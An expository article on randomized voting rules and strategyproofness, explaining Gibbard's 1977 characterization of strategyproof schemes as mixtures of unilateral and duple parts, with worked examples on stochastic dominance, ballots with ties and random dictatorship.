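# Randomized voting rules and strategyproofness

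## Voting rules that return lotteries

A voting rule chooses one option for a group based on its members' preferences, and most familiar rules do this by counting votes. A randomized voting rule uses the ballots to set each option's chance of winning, then draws the winner according to those chances. Brandt (2017) notes in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of the field, that ancient Athenians chose officials by lot and saw this as a mark of democracy. Even rules considered deterministic usually break ties by lot.

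Voters can often do better by lying about their preferences, which gives researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, another reason to consider chance. Suppose nine people choose among a, b and c by plurality, so the option with the most first places wins. Four rank a first, four rank b first, and the ninth ranks c above b above a. If ties go to the earlier letter, a wins, which is the ninth voter's worst result. If that voter ranks b first instead, b wins by five votes to four.

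*Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory* (Lederer, 2023) cites an estimate that at least 10% of participants in the United Kingdom's 2019 general election voted for a party other than their favourite because they thought it had a better chance of winning. Theorists prove the merits of a voting rule by assuming that voters report their true preferences, so when voters don't, even a good rule can miss the option that most people want.

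A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that few voting rules have this property when there are three or more options. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule selects a single winner from rankings without using chance, a voter can sometimes gain by lying, unless one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners (a dictatorship) or at most two options can ever win.

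The theorem applies only to rules that don't use chance, so rules that return lotteries may escape its conclusion. Critics of the theorem dislike this assumption most, because a rule that must always name one winner can conflict with basic fairness. If one of two voters wants a and the other wants b, any deterministic choice favours either a voter or an option, while a coin toss treats both voters and both options equally.

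### Profiles, lotteries and schemes

The standard model comes from Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). A group of n voters must choose exactly one of m alternatives. Each voter ranks all the alternatives, and the list of all n rankings is called a profile. A lottery assigns each alternative a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. With alternatives a, b and c, for example, the lottery (1/2, 1/2, 0) gives a and b an equal chance and c no chance. A social decision scheme is a function that returns a lottery for every possible profile. Deterministic rules are the special case in which every lottery gives one alternative probability one. Gibbard's ballots allow no ties, and his main theorem fails in its original form if voters may rank two alternatives as equally good.

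The probabilities can be used to draw a single winner, or they can be read as shares. Three people in one office might give each person's favourite radio station a third of the day, or a town might split a grant among several projects. Aziz (2020) thinks the approach is especially useful for sharing time and budgets, given that many people dislike making important decisions by chance. Sharing also avoids a danger that Brandt describes, that the draw selects an alternative which a majority would gladly overturn. Results about lotteries apply to shares only to the extent that voters value shares in proportion to their size, which is plausible for hours of music but much less so for a half-built bridge.

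When the group has to actually draw the outcome at random, whether a lottery is acceptable depends largely on the occasion. Brandt expects that electing a political leader by lottery would be controversial, but finds it quite natural to pick a restaurant or an employee of the day that way. Acceptability also depends on how often the group votes and how much randomness the rule involves.

Four properties recur in the literature. A scheme is anonymous if exchanging ballots among the voters never changes the lottery, and neutral if renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames them the same way in the lottery. It is unanimous if an alternative wins for certain whenever every voter ranks it first. It is ex post efficient (efficient after the draw) if an alternative has no chance of winning whenever every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. Ex post efficiency implies unanimity,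 because if every voter ranks an alternative first, they all prefer it to each of the others, which therefore have no chance. A unanimous scheme need not be ex post efficient. If one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks b, a, c, they have no shared first choice, so a unanimous scheme could still give some probability to c, which both rank last.

The majority margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. An alternative with a positive margin over every other alternative is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet. Many social choice theorists hold that a Condorcet winner should be elected whenever there is one, but some profiles have none.

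A small profile with three voters and four alternatives brings out most of the conflicts among these properties:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | d | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | d | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | d | a | b |

Every voter ranks d second, and d is the Condorcet winner. It beats a with the support of voters 2 and 3, b with the support of voters 1 and 3, and c with the support of voters 1 and 2, each time by two votes to one. The other three alternatives form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, also by two votes to one. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, give this sort of situation, with sharp disagreement about the best alternative and a common second choice, as their reason for wanting rules that can compromise. Ex post efficiency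 doesn't rule out any alternative here, because there is no pair in which every voter prefers the same one.

In this profile, renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns voter 1's ballot into voter 2's, voter 2's into voter 3's, and voter 3's into voter 1's. Any anonymous and neutral scheme must therefore give a, b and c equal probabilities, which leaves only d's probability open. If the voters strike d from their ballots, the lottery must be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so no deterministic rule can be both anonymous and neutral.

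### How voters compare lotteries

Whether a voter gains by lying depends on which lottery they prefer, and their ranking of the alternatives does not determine this. For example, a voter who ranks a over b over c may or may not prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c. Gibbard therefore uses expected utility. Each voter has a utility function, which assigns a number to each alternative, and the value of a lottery is the average of these numbers weighted by the probabilities. A utility function fits a ranking if it assigns higher numbers to higher-ranked alternatives.

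John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility. One of these conditions, independence, requires that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q still prefer the one containing p after the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. People systematically violate independence, as Brandt (2026) stresses in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*, so assuming it is an idealization.

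Voters are usually asked only for rankings, not utilities. In Brandt's view, people are often unaware of their full preferences among lotteries, and any utilities they reported are liable to be arbitrary. Lotteries are then compared using stochastic dominance, which holds whatever utilities underlie the rankings. Lottery p dominates lottery q for a voter if, for every k, p gives the voter's k best alternatives at least as much total probability as q does.

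The link with expected utility is easiest to see by climbing the ranking from the bottom. Take a voter with a over b over c and a lottery p. Write P₁ for the probability of a, and P₂ for the probability of a or b together. The voter is sure of at least the utility of c. With probability P₂ the result is at least as good as b, which adds the step from c to b, and with probability P₁ it is a, which adds the step from b to a. So the expected utility of p is

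u(c) + P₂ · [u(b) − u(c)] + P₁ · [u(a) − u(b)].

Both steps are positive for any utility function that fits the ranking. If p gives at least as much probability as q to the top alternative and to the top two together, each term is at least as large for p as for q, so p has at least as high an expected utility whatever the sizes of the steps. If the two lotteries differ, at least one term is larger for p, so p's expected utility is strictly higher. The same argument works with more alternatives, which only add more steps.

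The converse also holds. If p does not dominate q, then for some k, q puts more probability on the voter's top k alternatives. Suppose nearly all of the voter's difference in utility is between the k-th alternative and the next. Then the voter cares almost only about getting one of the top k, and so prefers q. Therefore p dominates q exactly when p gives at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking.

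For the voter who ranks a over b over c, (1/2, 1/2, 0) dominates (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) because it gives a higher probability to the best alternative (1/2 rather than 1/3) and to the best two together (1 rather than 2/3). Neither b for certain nor (1/2, 0, 1/2) dominates the other. The lottery (1/2, 0, 1/2) gives a higher probability to the best alternative (1/2 rather than 0), but b for certain gives a higher probability to the best two together (1 rather than 1/2). The voter prefers b for certain if b is worth more than the average of a and c, and the lottery if b is worth less.

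The three-voter profile has the same gap. On a scale where voter 1's utility is 1 for a and 0 for c, this voter prefers d for certain to an equal chance of a, b or c if d is worth at least 1/2. If d is worth only 0.1, the voter prefers the lottery, because the chance of a alone contributes 1/3 to its expected utility. The other two voters face the same comparison with the letters changed. Rankings do not record how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another, so the ballots do not determine whether even an obvious compromise like d is better than the lottery.

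### Strategyproof and weakly strategyproof

Strategyproofness has two definitions because sometimes neither of two lotteries dominates the other. Under Gibbard's definition, a scheme is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, for any ballots from the other voters and any utility function consistent with the voter's true ranking. This means that the lottery from an honest ballot must dominate every lottery the voter could get by lying. A scheme is weakly strategyproof if no misreport raises a voter's expected utility under every such utility function, which means that no lie leads to a different lottery that dominates the honest one. Brandt traces this weaker notion to work by Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler in 1986.

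Suppose a voter who ranks a over b over c would get b for certain by telling the truth and a 50% chance each of a and c by lying. If the voter's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 1 and 0, lying raises expected utility from 1 to 5. If they are 10, 9 and 0, lying lowers it from 9 to 5. Under Gibbard's definition, the lie is a successful manipulation because some voter with that ranking could gain from it. Under the weak definition it is not, because not every voter with that ranking would gain.

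Some schemes fail even the weak test, including plurality with ties broken by a fair coin instead of alphabetically. In the nine-voter example, a and b each win with probability 1/2 if everyone votes honestly. The ninth voter ranks c over b over a, and can make b win for certain by putting b first. The probability of c stays at zero, while the probability of c or b rises from 1/2 to 1, so the lie raises the voter's expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. Randomizing only to break ties fairly therefore does not by itself make a deterministic rule strategyproof.

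The right definition depends partly on what one wants from it. Gibbard's version gives a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the voters' utilities, which is the main reason most of the literature calls it simply "strategyproof". Brandt objects that it can rule out a scheme because of contrived and very unlikely utility functions. Far fewer rules meet Gibbard's stricter standard, and Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, design a large family of schemes that meet only the weak one.

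### Gibbard's three schemes

Strategyproof schemes in the strong sense do exist, and Gibbard gives three examples.

In Scheme 1, everyone puts their ballot in a hat, someone draws one at random, and the alternative at the top of that ballot wins. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the winner, so a voter who ranks anything but their true favourite first can only make the result worse for themselves. The lower rankings have no effect, so lying about them achieves nothing.

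In Scheme 2, someone draws the names of two alternatives from the hat, and the ballots decide between them by majority vote. No voter can influence which pair is drawn. A false ballot therefore matters only if it reverses the voter's true preference between those two and swings the majority, in which case the voter gets the alternative they like less. Gibbard used this scheme to correct the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who had concluded that only variants of the ballot-drawing method could elicit honest votes. Scheme 2 is a counterexample, at least on the natural reading of "variants".

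Scheme 3 tosses a coin, then uses Scheme 1 on heads and Scheme 2 on tails. Since the coin is independent of the ballots and honesty is best under either scheme, honesty is best overall. Brandt and colleagues point out that this argument applies more generally. A voter's expected utility from a mixture of two schemes is the weighted average of the expected utilities from each, so a lie that raised the average would have to raise at least one of them. No lie can do that if both schemes are strategyproof, so any mixture of strategyproof schemes in fixed proportions is also strategyproof.

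All three schemes are more robust than the definition requires. Even a voter who knew in advance how the coin would land and which slips would be drawn could not gain by lying, so the doubts about expected utility matter little for these schemes.

Applied to the three-voter profile, they give the following lotteries:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 (draw a ballot) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
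| Scheme 2 (draw a pair) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Scheme 3 (toss a coin between them) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under Scheme 2 there are six equally likely pairs. Alternative d is in three of them and wins all three, and each of the others wins one. Suppose voter 1 tries to help a by ranking d, its strongest rival, last and submits a, b, c, d. Now d loses to b and c, and the lottery becomes 1/6 for a, 1/3 for b, 1/3 for c and 1/6 for d. The honest lottery dominates this one because the misreport leaves the chance of a unchanged, cuts the chance of getting one of voter 1's two true favourites, a or d, from 2/3 to 1/3, and doubles the chance of c, voter 1's worst alternative.

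Gibbard calls these schemes "unattractive". Scheme 1 never elects d, however much everyone likes it as a second choice. Scheme 2 is not unanimous, because the pair drawn from the hat may not include the alternative that every voter ranks first. If all three voters submitted the ballot a, d, b, c, it would choose a half the time, d a third of the time and b a sixth of the time. Scheme 3 partly shares both defects.

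Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or can choose only from one fixed pair of alternatives. This in general rules out a scheme that identifies the best alternatives in some sensible way and leaves only the choice among them to chance. The coin in the nine-voter election was an attempt at such a scheme.

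## Gibbard's 1977 characterization of strategyproof schemes

Gibbard stated his theorem in a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture of *unilateral* schemes, which depend only on one fixed voter's ballot, and *duple* schemes, which can choose only from one fixed pair of alternatives. The weights in the mixture can't depend on the ballots, so a group could run any strategyproof scheme by drawing a slip from a hat before anyone votes. Each slip would name either a voter, whose ballot alone would count, or two alternatives, one of which would win.

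Not every such mixture is strategyproof. A scheme that elects voter 1's last choice is unilateral, but voter 1 gains by reversing the ballot. A scheme that elects whichever of a and b fewer voters prefer is duple, and voters can gain in the same way. The strong version excludes such parts. A scheme is strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture of parts that are each unilateral or duple and also *localized* and *non-perverse*, two conditions on how the lottery responds to a small change on one ballot.

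Later authors often include strategyproofness in the definitions of unilateral and duple. Brandt and colleagues, for example, call a scheme unilateral only if it depends on one voter's ballot and is strategyproof, and they also require duples to be strategyproof. With these definitions, a scheme is strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture of unilaterals and duples. This statement is shorter, but one direction is now trivial, because any mixture of strategyproof schemes is strategyproof. It also doesn't specify what a strategyproof unilateral or duple looks like.

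*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) shows with two examples that unilateral and duple schemes suit very different aims. If a designer wants to favour alternatives that many voters rank first, the best strategyproof schemes mix only dictatorships, which are unilateral. If the designer wants to avoid alternatives that many voters rank last, the best ones mix only duple schemes, namely majority votes between two alternatives.

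### What a swap can do

A swap reverses two adjacent alternatives on one voter's ballot and changes nothing else. A scheme is localized if swapping x and y leaves the probability of every other alternative unchanged. Because the probabilities add up to one, y then gains whatever x loses. A scheme is non-perverse if moving an alternative up one place never lowers its probability. Under a scheme with both properties, a voter who swaps y above x can only shift probability from x to y or leave the probabilities unchanged.

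Gibbard calls a scheme "localized" if, whenever a voter changes a ballot but the same alternatives fill the top places, in any order, their total probability stays the same. This is equivalent to requiring that swapping two adjacent alternatives leaves every other alternative's probability unchanged. Suppose a voter swaps adjacent alternatives x and y, and z is a third alternative. The alternatives above z are the same before and after the swap, so their total probability can't change, and neither can the total with z included. The difference between these totals is z's probability, so it stays the same too. Conversely, a voter can rearrange a top group and everything below it by adjacent swaps within the group and within the rest, and none of these swaps changes the group's total probability.

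Gibbard's coin-toss scheme draws a ballot on heads and a pair of alternatives on tails. In an example with two voters and three alternatives, voter 1 ranks a, b, c and voter 2 ranks b, c, a. If they disagree on the pair drawn, a fair coin settles it.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a ballot | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Draw a pair | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Toss a coin between them | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
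| The same, after voter 2 swaps b and c | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 |

The swap leaves a's probability at 5/12 and moves 1/3 from b to c. Voter 2's ballot decides the outcome with probability 1/4 (heads, then one ballot out of two), and its top choice is now c, so the ballot draw moves 1/4. The pair draw moves the other 1/12, because the pair b and c comes up with probability 1/6 and the swap turns a certain win for b into an even chance.

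Plurality with ties broken by a fair coin is not localized. In the nine-voter election, the ninth voter can make b win for certain by swapping c and b at the top of the ballot. This lowers a's probability of winning from 1/2 to 0, even though the voter has not moved a.

A localized, non-perverse duple for x and y can depend only on which voters prefer x to y, and extra support for x can never lower x's probability of winning. Simple majority qualifies, and so does a rule that elects x only with two-thirds support. A unilateral part could give the voter's first choice a probability of 5/6 and the second choice 1/6, or let the voter choose from a fixed shortlist, so it need not be a dictatorship.

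Swaps have only this local effect because the ballots are rankings. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, point out that if voters report utilities instead, a change in the utility of one alternative could in principle affect the probabilities of all of them, which makes such schemes much harder to analyse. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that even with utility ballots, random dictatorships are still the only schemes that are both unanimous and strategyproof.

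### Why honesty comes down to swaps

In the first main step of the proof, Gibbard shows that a scheme is strategyproof exactly when it is localized and non-perverse. He does this by constructing, for each kind of violation, a voter who would benefit from it.

Suppose a scheme is not localized. Then there is a voter with a group X of top alternatives who can raise the group's total probability, from p to p + ε, by submitting a ballot with the same group on top. (If the change lowers the total instead, exchange the roles of the true and the false ballot.) Let this voter's utilities lie between 1 and 1 + ε for alternatives in X, and between 0 and ε for all others, with both upper limits excluded. Honesty then yields less than

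p · (1 + ε) + (1 − p) · ε = p + ε.

The lie yields at least p + ε, because the voter gets something worth at least 1 with that probability. So the lie pays.

In the nine-voter election, X consists of c and b, and ε is 1/2. If the ninth voter has utilities of 1.4 for c, 1 for b and 0 for a, she expects a utility of 0.5 from voting honestly and 1 from the swap.

Now suppose the scheme is localized but perverse, so that moving y up past x on some ballot lowers y's probability by ε. Then x gains exactly ε, because the other alternatives' probabilities can't change. A voter who prefers x to y can therefore move y up and raise their expected utility by ε times the difference between the utilities of x and y.

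It remains to show that a voter cannot gain by lying if the scheme has both properties. A voter can turn an honest ballot into any false one through a series of swaps, each moving an alternative up past one the voter truly prefers. To get from a, b, c to c, b, a, for example, the voter moves c past b, then c past a, then b past a. Each swap can only shift probability from a better alternative to a worse one, so no swap raises the voter's expected utility.

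This greatly reduces the work of checking a scheme. With five alternatives there are 120 possible rankings, so a voter has 119 ways to misreport, but only four of them swap a pair of neighbouring alternatives. Mennle and Seuken (2020) note in *An Axiomatic Decomposition of Strategyproofness for Ordinal Mechanism with Indifferences* that the number of conditions in the usual definition makes it impractical to search by computer for good strategyproof rules.

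The proof relies on voters who, as ε gets smaller, become almost indifferent within the top group and almost indifferent among the rest. If no such voters exist, more schemes are strategyproof. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies schemes that need to be strategyproof only for a chosen set of utility functions. One of them elects an alternative with certainty if all voters, or all but one, rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot.

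Suppose two of four voters rank x first, a third ranks z first and the fourth ranks y over x over z. Honest voting gives x a probability of 1/2 and y and z 1/4 each. If the fourth voter swaps y and x, x wins for certain and z's probability falls from 1/4 to 0, so the scheme isn't localized. But the swap benefits this voter only if they prefer x to z by more than they prefer y to x. Lederer proves that under this scheme no voter can gain by lying if they prefer their first choice to their second by at least as much as they prefer their second to their last.

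### Taking a scheme apart

The rest of the proof takes a strategyproof scheme and finds its unilateral and duple parts. The coin-toss scheme with three voters and three alternatives is a convenient example. Suppose voter 1 moves y up past x. If x was at the top of the ballot, the ballot draw shifts 1/6 from x to y, because voter 1's ballot decides the outcome with that probability. If the other two voters disagree about x and y, voter 1 also decides the majority between them, and the pair draw shifts another 1/6. The total shift is therefore:

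| | Others agree about x and y | Others disagree |
|---|---|---|
| x was first on voter 1's ballot | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| x was second | 0 | 1/6 |

Gibbard proves that the table would have the same structure for any localized scheme. Two facts are needed.

The shift depends only on voter 1's ballot and on how the others rank x against y. Suppose voter 2 swaps some other pair of alternatives. At least one of x and y is outside that pair. If it is y, voter 2's swap leaves y's probability unchanged, whether or not voter 1 has already moved y, so y gains the same amount from voter 1's move in both cases. If it is x, the same argument applies to x's loss, which equals y's gain. Through a series of such swaps, the other voters can rearrange their ballots in any way that keeps their order of x and y without affecting the shift.

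The other fact is that the shift is the sum of two terms, one for voter 1's ballot and one for the others' opinions about x and y. In the table, going from the left column to the right adds 1/6 in both rows. To see why, suppose voter 1 casts the same ballot in two situations but the others rank x and y differently. By the previous argument, we can move x and y to the last two places on all the other ballots, keeping their order, without changing the shift. Voter 1 can make the swap by a detour, moving y and then x to the bottom of the ballot, swapping them there, and bringing them back up in the new order. Every step except the swap at the bottom moves x or y past a third alternative, which the others rank above x and y in both situations. These steps therefore have the same effect in both situations, and only the effect of the swap at the bottom can differ. So the others' opinions make the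 same difference to the shift wherever x and y stand on voter 1's ballot.

Gibbard can now separate what each voter controls alone. Voter 1's *unilateral component* gives x the amount

min [probability of x − probability of x after voter 1 moves it to the bottom],

where the minimum is over all ballots the other voters might cast. This is the least that voter 1 adds to x's chances by ranking it where they do instead of last. In the example, the minimum occurs when the other two voters agree about every pair that involves x. Voter 1's first choice then gets 1/6 and the second choice gets nothing. The component is a dictatorship with a weight of 1/6.

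This minimum behaves regularly, even though different ballots from the others might produce it for different alternatives. As x moves up, it passes other alternatives one at a time, and the only part of the others' ballots that affects each gain is how they rank x against the alternative it passes. They can rank x above or below each of these alternatives independently, so a single set of ballots can minimize all the gains at once. A swap therefore causes the smallest shift under the component that it can cause under the whole scheme, so the component is itself localized and non-perverse.

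Next, Gibbard subtracts all the unilateral components from the scheme, along with any probability that an alternative keeps even when every voter ranks it last. This probability, which is zero in the example, doesn't depend on any ballot, so it also counts as unilateral. The subtraction removes the term for the voter's own ballot. In the table, it takes 1/6 off the upper row, so both rows become 0 and 1/6. Afterward, the effect of a swap depends only on how the voters rank the two swapped alternatives.

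This allows the remainder to split into pairs. We start with x last on every ballot, where its remaining probability is zero, and move it up one place at a time to where the voters ranked it. Each time x passes some alternative w, we credit the gain to the pair x and w. The gain depends only on how the voters rank these two against each other, so the pair's total credit is the probability of x in a duple scheme for that pair. Adding up the pairs gives all of x's remaining probability. In the example, each pair has a weight of 1/6, which goes to the majority winner. The full scheme is therefore a mixture of three dictatorships and three majority votes, each with a weight of 1/6.

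### More than one way to split a scheme

With two voters, the coin-toss scheme again splits naturally into dictatorships and pairs. For the ballots a, b, c and b, c, a, the parts contribute the following amounts to the lottery:

| Part | Weight | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's favourite | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2's favourite | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| a against b | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
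| a against c | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| b against c | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

Gibbard's recipe gives a different decomposition. When one of two voters reverses a pair, the result goes either from a certain win to a tie or from a tie to a certain loss. Either change shifts 1/12, half of the pair's weight, so the minimum shift is 1/12 however the other voter ranks the pair. The recipe assigns this amount to the voter who makes the swap. Each voter's unilateral component therefore gives 5/12 to their first choice and 1/12 to their second. Voter 1 contributes 5/12 to a and 1/12 to b, and voter 2 contributes 5/12 to b and 1/12 to c. The total is the same lottery, (5/12, 1/2, 1/12), but no weight is left for the pairs.

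The scheme is both a mixture of duples and a mixture of unilaterals. Tossing a coin when the two voters disagree about a pair has the same effect as drawing one of them at random to decide it. The pair and the voter can be drawn in either order. Drawing the pair first gives the mixture of duples, and drawing the voter first gives the mixture of unilaterals.

Brandt and colleagues give the randomized Borda rule as the general case. An alternative earns one point each time a voter ranks it above another alternative, and its probability of being chosen is proportional to its points. For any number of voters, this rule is both a mixture of unilaterals and a mixture of duples. So the theorem guarantees that a strategyproof scheme can be split into unilaterals and duples, but the share of unilaterals may depend on the split. For anonymous and neutral schemes, Salvador Barberà later found an easier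 description to work with, based on ranks and head-to-head support.

### Ballots with ties

Gibbard gives an example to show why his theorem fails if ballots may contain ties. A fixed dictator always gets one of their top-ranked alternatives. If the dictator ranks several alternatives equal first, a "prime henchman" picks a favourite from among them, and a fixed list settles any remaining ties. This serial dictatorship involves no chance, and nobody can gain by lying.

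However, the scheme is not a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. A duple part for x and y would give the two together a positive probability at every profile, but neither can win if the dictator ranks a third alternative alone at the top. A unilateral part that depends on another voter's ballot would sometimes elect an alternative that isn't among the dictator's favourites. Every part would therefore have to depend only on the dictator's ballot, but the henchman's ballot sometimes decides the winner.

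The part of the proof that reduces strategyproofness to small changes in a ballot also works with ties, after a modification. Mennle and Seuken replace swaps with *separations*, in which a voter splits a group of tied alternatives into an upper and a lower part. They prove that a scheme is strategyproof exactly when every separation meets three conditions. The total probability of each tied group above the split must stay the same, as must that of each group below it. If the probabilities of the two parts change, the upper part's total must rise and the lower part's must fall. With five alternatives, there are 541 possible ballots when ties are allowed, but never more than 32 separations to check for each.

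The serial dictatorship passes this test, so the failure must come later in the proof, where the scheme splits into parts. With strict rankings, the effect of a swap depends only on the voter's own ballot and on how the others rank the two alternatives. With ties, it can also depend on where the others place a third alternative. Suppose the henchman swaps a and b at the top of their ballot. If the dictator ranks a and b equal first with c below them, the winner changes from a to b. If the dictator ranks c first with a and b tied below, c wins both before and after the swap.

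Gibbard thought the theorem still mattered when ballots can contain ties, because any strategyproof scheme for such ballots must coincide with a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes whenever no ballot contains a tie. He considered such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. He therefore considered a scheme defective if it reduces to such a mixture for a whole class of profiles, even if it does better on others.

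How much this matters depends on how often voters cast ballots without ties. If voters rank a few candidates they have clear views about, most ballots may have no ties. If they only sort proposals into acceptable and unacceptable ones, every ballot with three or more proposals contains a tie, and the defect Gibbard describes never arises. It also depends on whether one agrees that all such mixtures are defective, which is a value judgement he does not prove.

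Later results support his pessimism when voters' preferences are unrestricted. According to Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong's *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), Hylland and, much later, Shasikanta Nandeibam examined ballots with arbitrary ties and found that the only reasonable strategyproof schemes are weak random dictatorships. Roughly, these schemes draw a voter with fixed probabilities and choose from among that voter's favourites.

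### Rules without chance

Gibbard draws three corollaries from the theorem. The first shows that an efficiency condition leads to random dictatorship, and the second shows that a stronger efficiency condition leads to outright dictatorship. The third is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that don't use chance, so the 1977 paper also provides a new proof of that theorem.

A deterministic rule gives each alternative a probability of either zero or one. If it is strategyproof and ballots contain no ties, it must be a mixture of unilateral and duple parts. Suppose x wins for certain at some profile. Then the weighted average of x's probabilities under the parts is one, and since none of them can exceed one, every part must elect x for certain. This holds at every profile, so each part is identical to the whole rule, which is therefore unilateral or duple.

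If the scheme is duple, at most two alternatives can win. If it is unilateral, one voter's ballot determines the winner, and strategyproofness requires that this voter get their favourite among the possible winners. For any possible winner x, some ballot lets the voter elect x. If a ballot with x at the top elected something else, a voter whose favourite is x would gain by submitting the ballot that elects x. The voter is therefore a dictator over the possible winners.

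This result still holds when ballots can contain ties. Gibbard shows that allowing ties adds no new possible winners. Suppose x could win only at a profile with ties. Start with strict ballots that all rank x first, where x has no chance of winning, and replace them one by one with the ballots from the profile with ties. At some point x's probability first rises above zero. The voter whose ballot changes at that step had ranked x first, so if they value x far more than anything else, they gain from the change and the rule isn't strategyproof. A similar argument shows that a voter who is a dictator when all ballots are strict still always gets one of their favourites when ties are allowed. Serial dictatorship is an example, since the henchman only influences which of the dictator's favourites wins.

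### Voters who judge shortlists

Some groups choose a shortlist first and the winner later, perhaps by a procedure that the voters don't know. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, ask whether randomization allows new strategyproof rules in this setting. Their rules return a lottery over sets of alternatives. Voters rank the sets by conditional expected utility, which is the average utility of a set's members, weighted by how likely the voter thinks each is to win if the final choice comes from that set. Suppose a voter has utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for a, b and c, and thinks their chances of winning are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The set of a and b is then worth (0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 2) / 0.8, or 1.375, to this voter. With equal chances it would be worth 1.5.

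If voters can hold any beliefs about these chances, the only unanimous and strategyproof rules are random dictatorships. Every shortlist then consists of one voter's favourite, so letting rules choose larger sets has no benefit.

More schemes are strategyproof if all voters treat the members of a set as equally likely to win. A *random bi-dictatorship* draws two voters with fixed probabilities, possibly the same voter twice, and shortlists their favourites. Honesty is best because replacing one's favourite on the shortlist with anything else lowers its average utility. This can fail when the chances are unequal. Suppose a voter values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0 and gives them chances of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the other voter's favourite is c, voting honestly gives a shortlist of a and c, with an expected utility of 5, while naming b gives a shortlist of b and c, with an expected utility of 8.

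Karmokar and colleagues prove that, when the chances are equal, random bi-dictatorships are the only unanimous and strategyproof rules, except when there are exactly three alternatives and at least four voters. In that case, there is a larger family, called the coalition-weighted rules. Each group of voters has a weight, and an alternative is shortlisted alone with probability equal to the weight of the group that ranks it first. Two alternatives are shortlisted together with probability equal to the weight of the group that ranks either one first, minus the weights of the two separate groups. The weights must meet a few conditions that keep these probabilities nonnegative and make them add up to one.

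In one of their examples with four voters, groups of one, two, three and four have weights of 0.09, 0.27, 0.59 and 1. If voters 1 and 2 favour a, voter 3 favours b and voter 4 favours c, the probabilities are:

| Shortlist | a | b | c | a and b | a and c | b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

No random bi-dictatorship produces these probabilities. Under such a rule, b and c would form the shortlist only if voters 3 and 4 were drawn, so that pair of voters would need a probability of 0.09. The example treats all voters alike, so every other pair of voters would have the same probability. The shortlist of a and b, which requires drawing voter 3 with voter 1 or voter 2, would then have probability 0.18 instead of 0.23. Deterministic strategyproof rules of this kind are always bi-dictatorships, so some randomized strategyproof rules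 here are not mixtures of deterministic strategyproof ones.

If the final choice is a fair draw from the shortlist, coalition-weighted rules can differ from random dictatorships in which shortlists they produce, but not in how likely each alternative is to win. In the example, a then wins with probability 0.27 + 0.23/2 + 0.23/2 = 0.5, and b and c win with probability 0.25 each, exactly as under a uniform random dictatorship. More generally, an alternative's chance of winning under a coalition-weighted rule depends only on which voters rank it first, and the three chances must add up to one however the voters divide among the alternatives. This is possible only if each voter adds a fixed amount to the chance of their favourite, as in a random dictatorship.

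## Random dictatorship

A random dictatorship draws a voter with fixed probabilities and chooses that voter's favourite alternative. In the uniform version, Gibbard's method of drawing a ballot from a hat, all voters are equally likely. His decomposition allows many other strategyproof schemes, but with three or more alternatives, only random dictatorships are also ex post efficient, meaning that they never choose an alternative when there is another that every voter prefers to it. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

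If one part of the mixture were a duple for x and y, it would always elect one of them, even when every voter ranks a third alternative z above both. Ex post efficiency requires that x and y have no chance of winning in that case, so the mixture can't contain a duple.

A unilateral part depends on only one voter's ballot, say voter k's. If every voter ranks x above y, the scheme must give y no probability, and so must each of its parts. Since the other ballots don't affect this part, it gives y no probability whenever k ranks x above y, even if everyone else ranks y first. This rules out every alternative except k's favourite, so the part is a dictatorship and the whole scheme is a mixture of dictatorships.

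The argument fails when there are only two alternatives, because there is no third alternative z. In that case, majority rule is ex post efficient and strategyproof but is not a random dictatorship.

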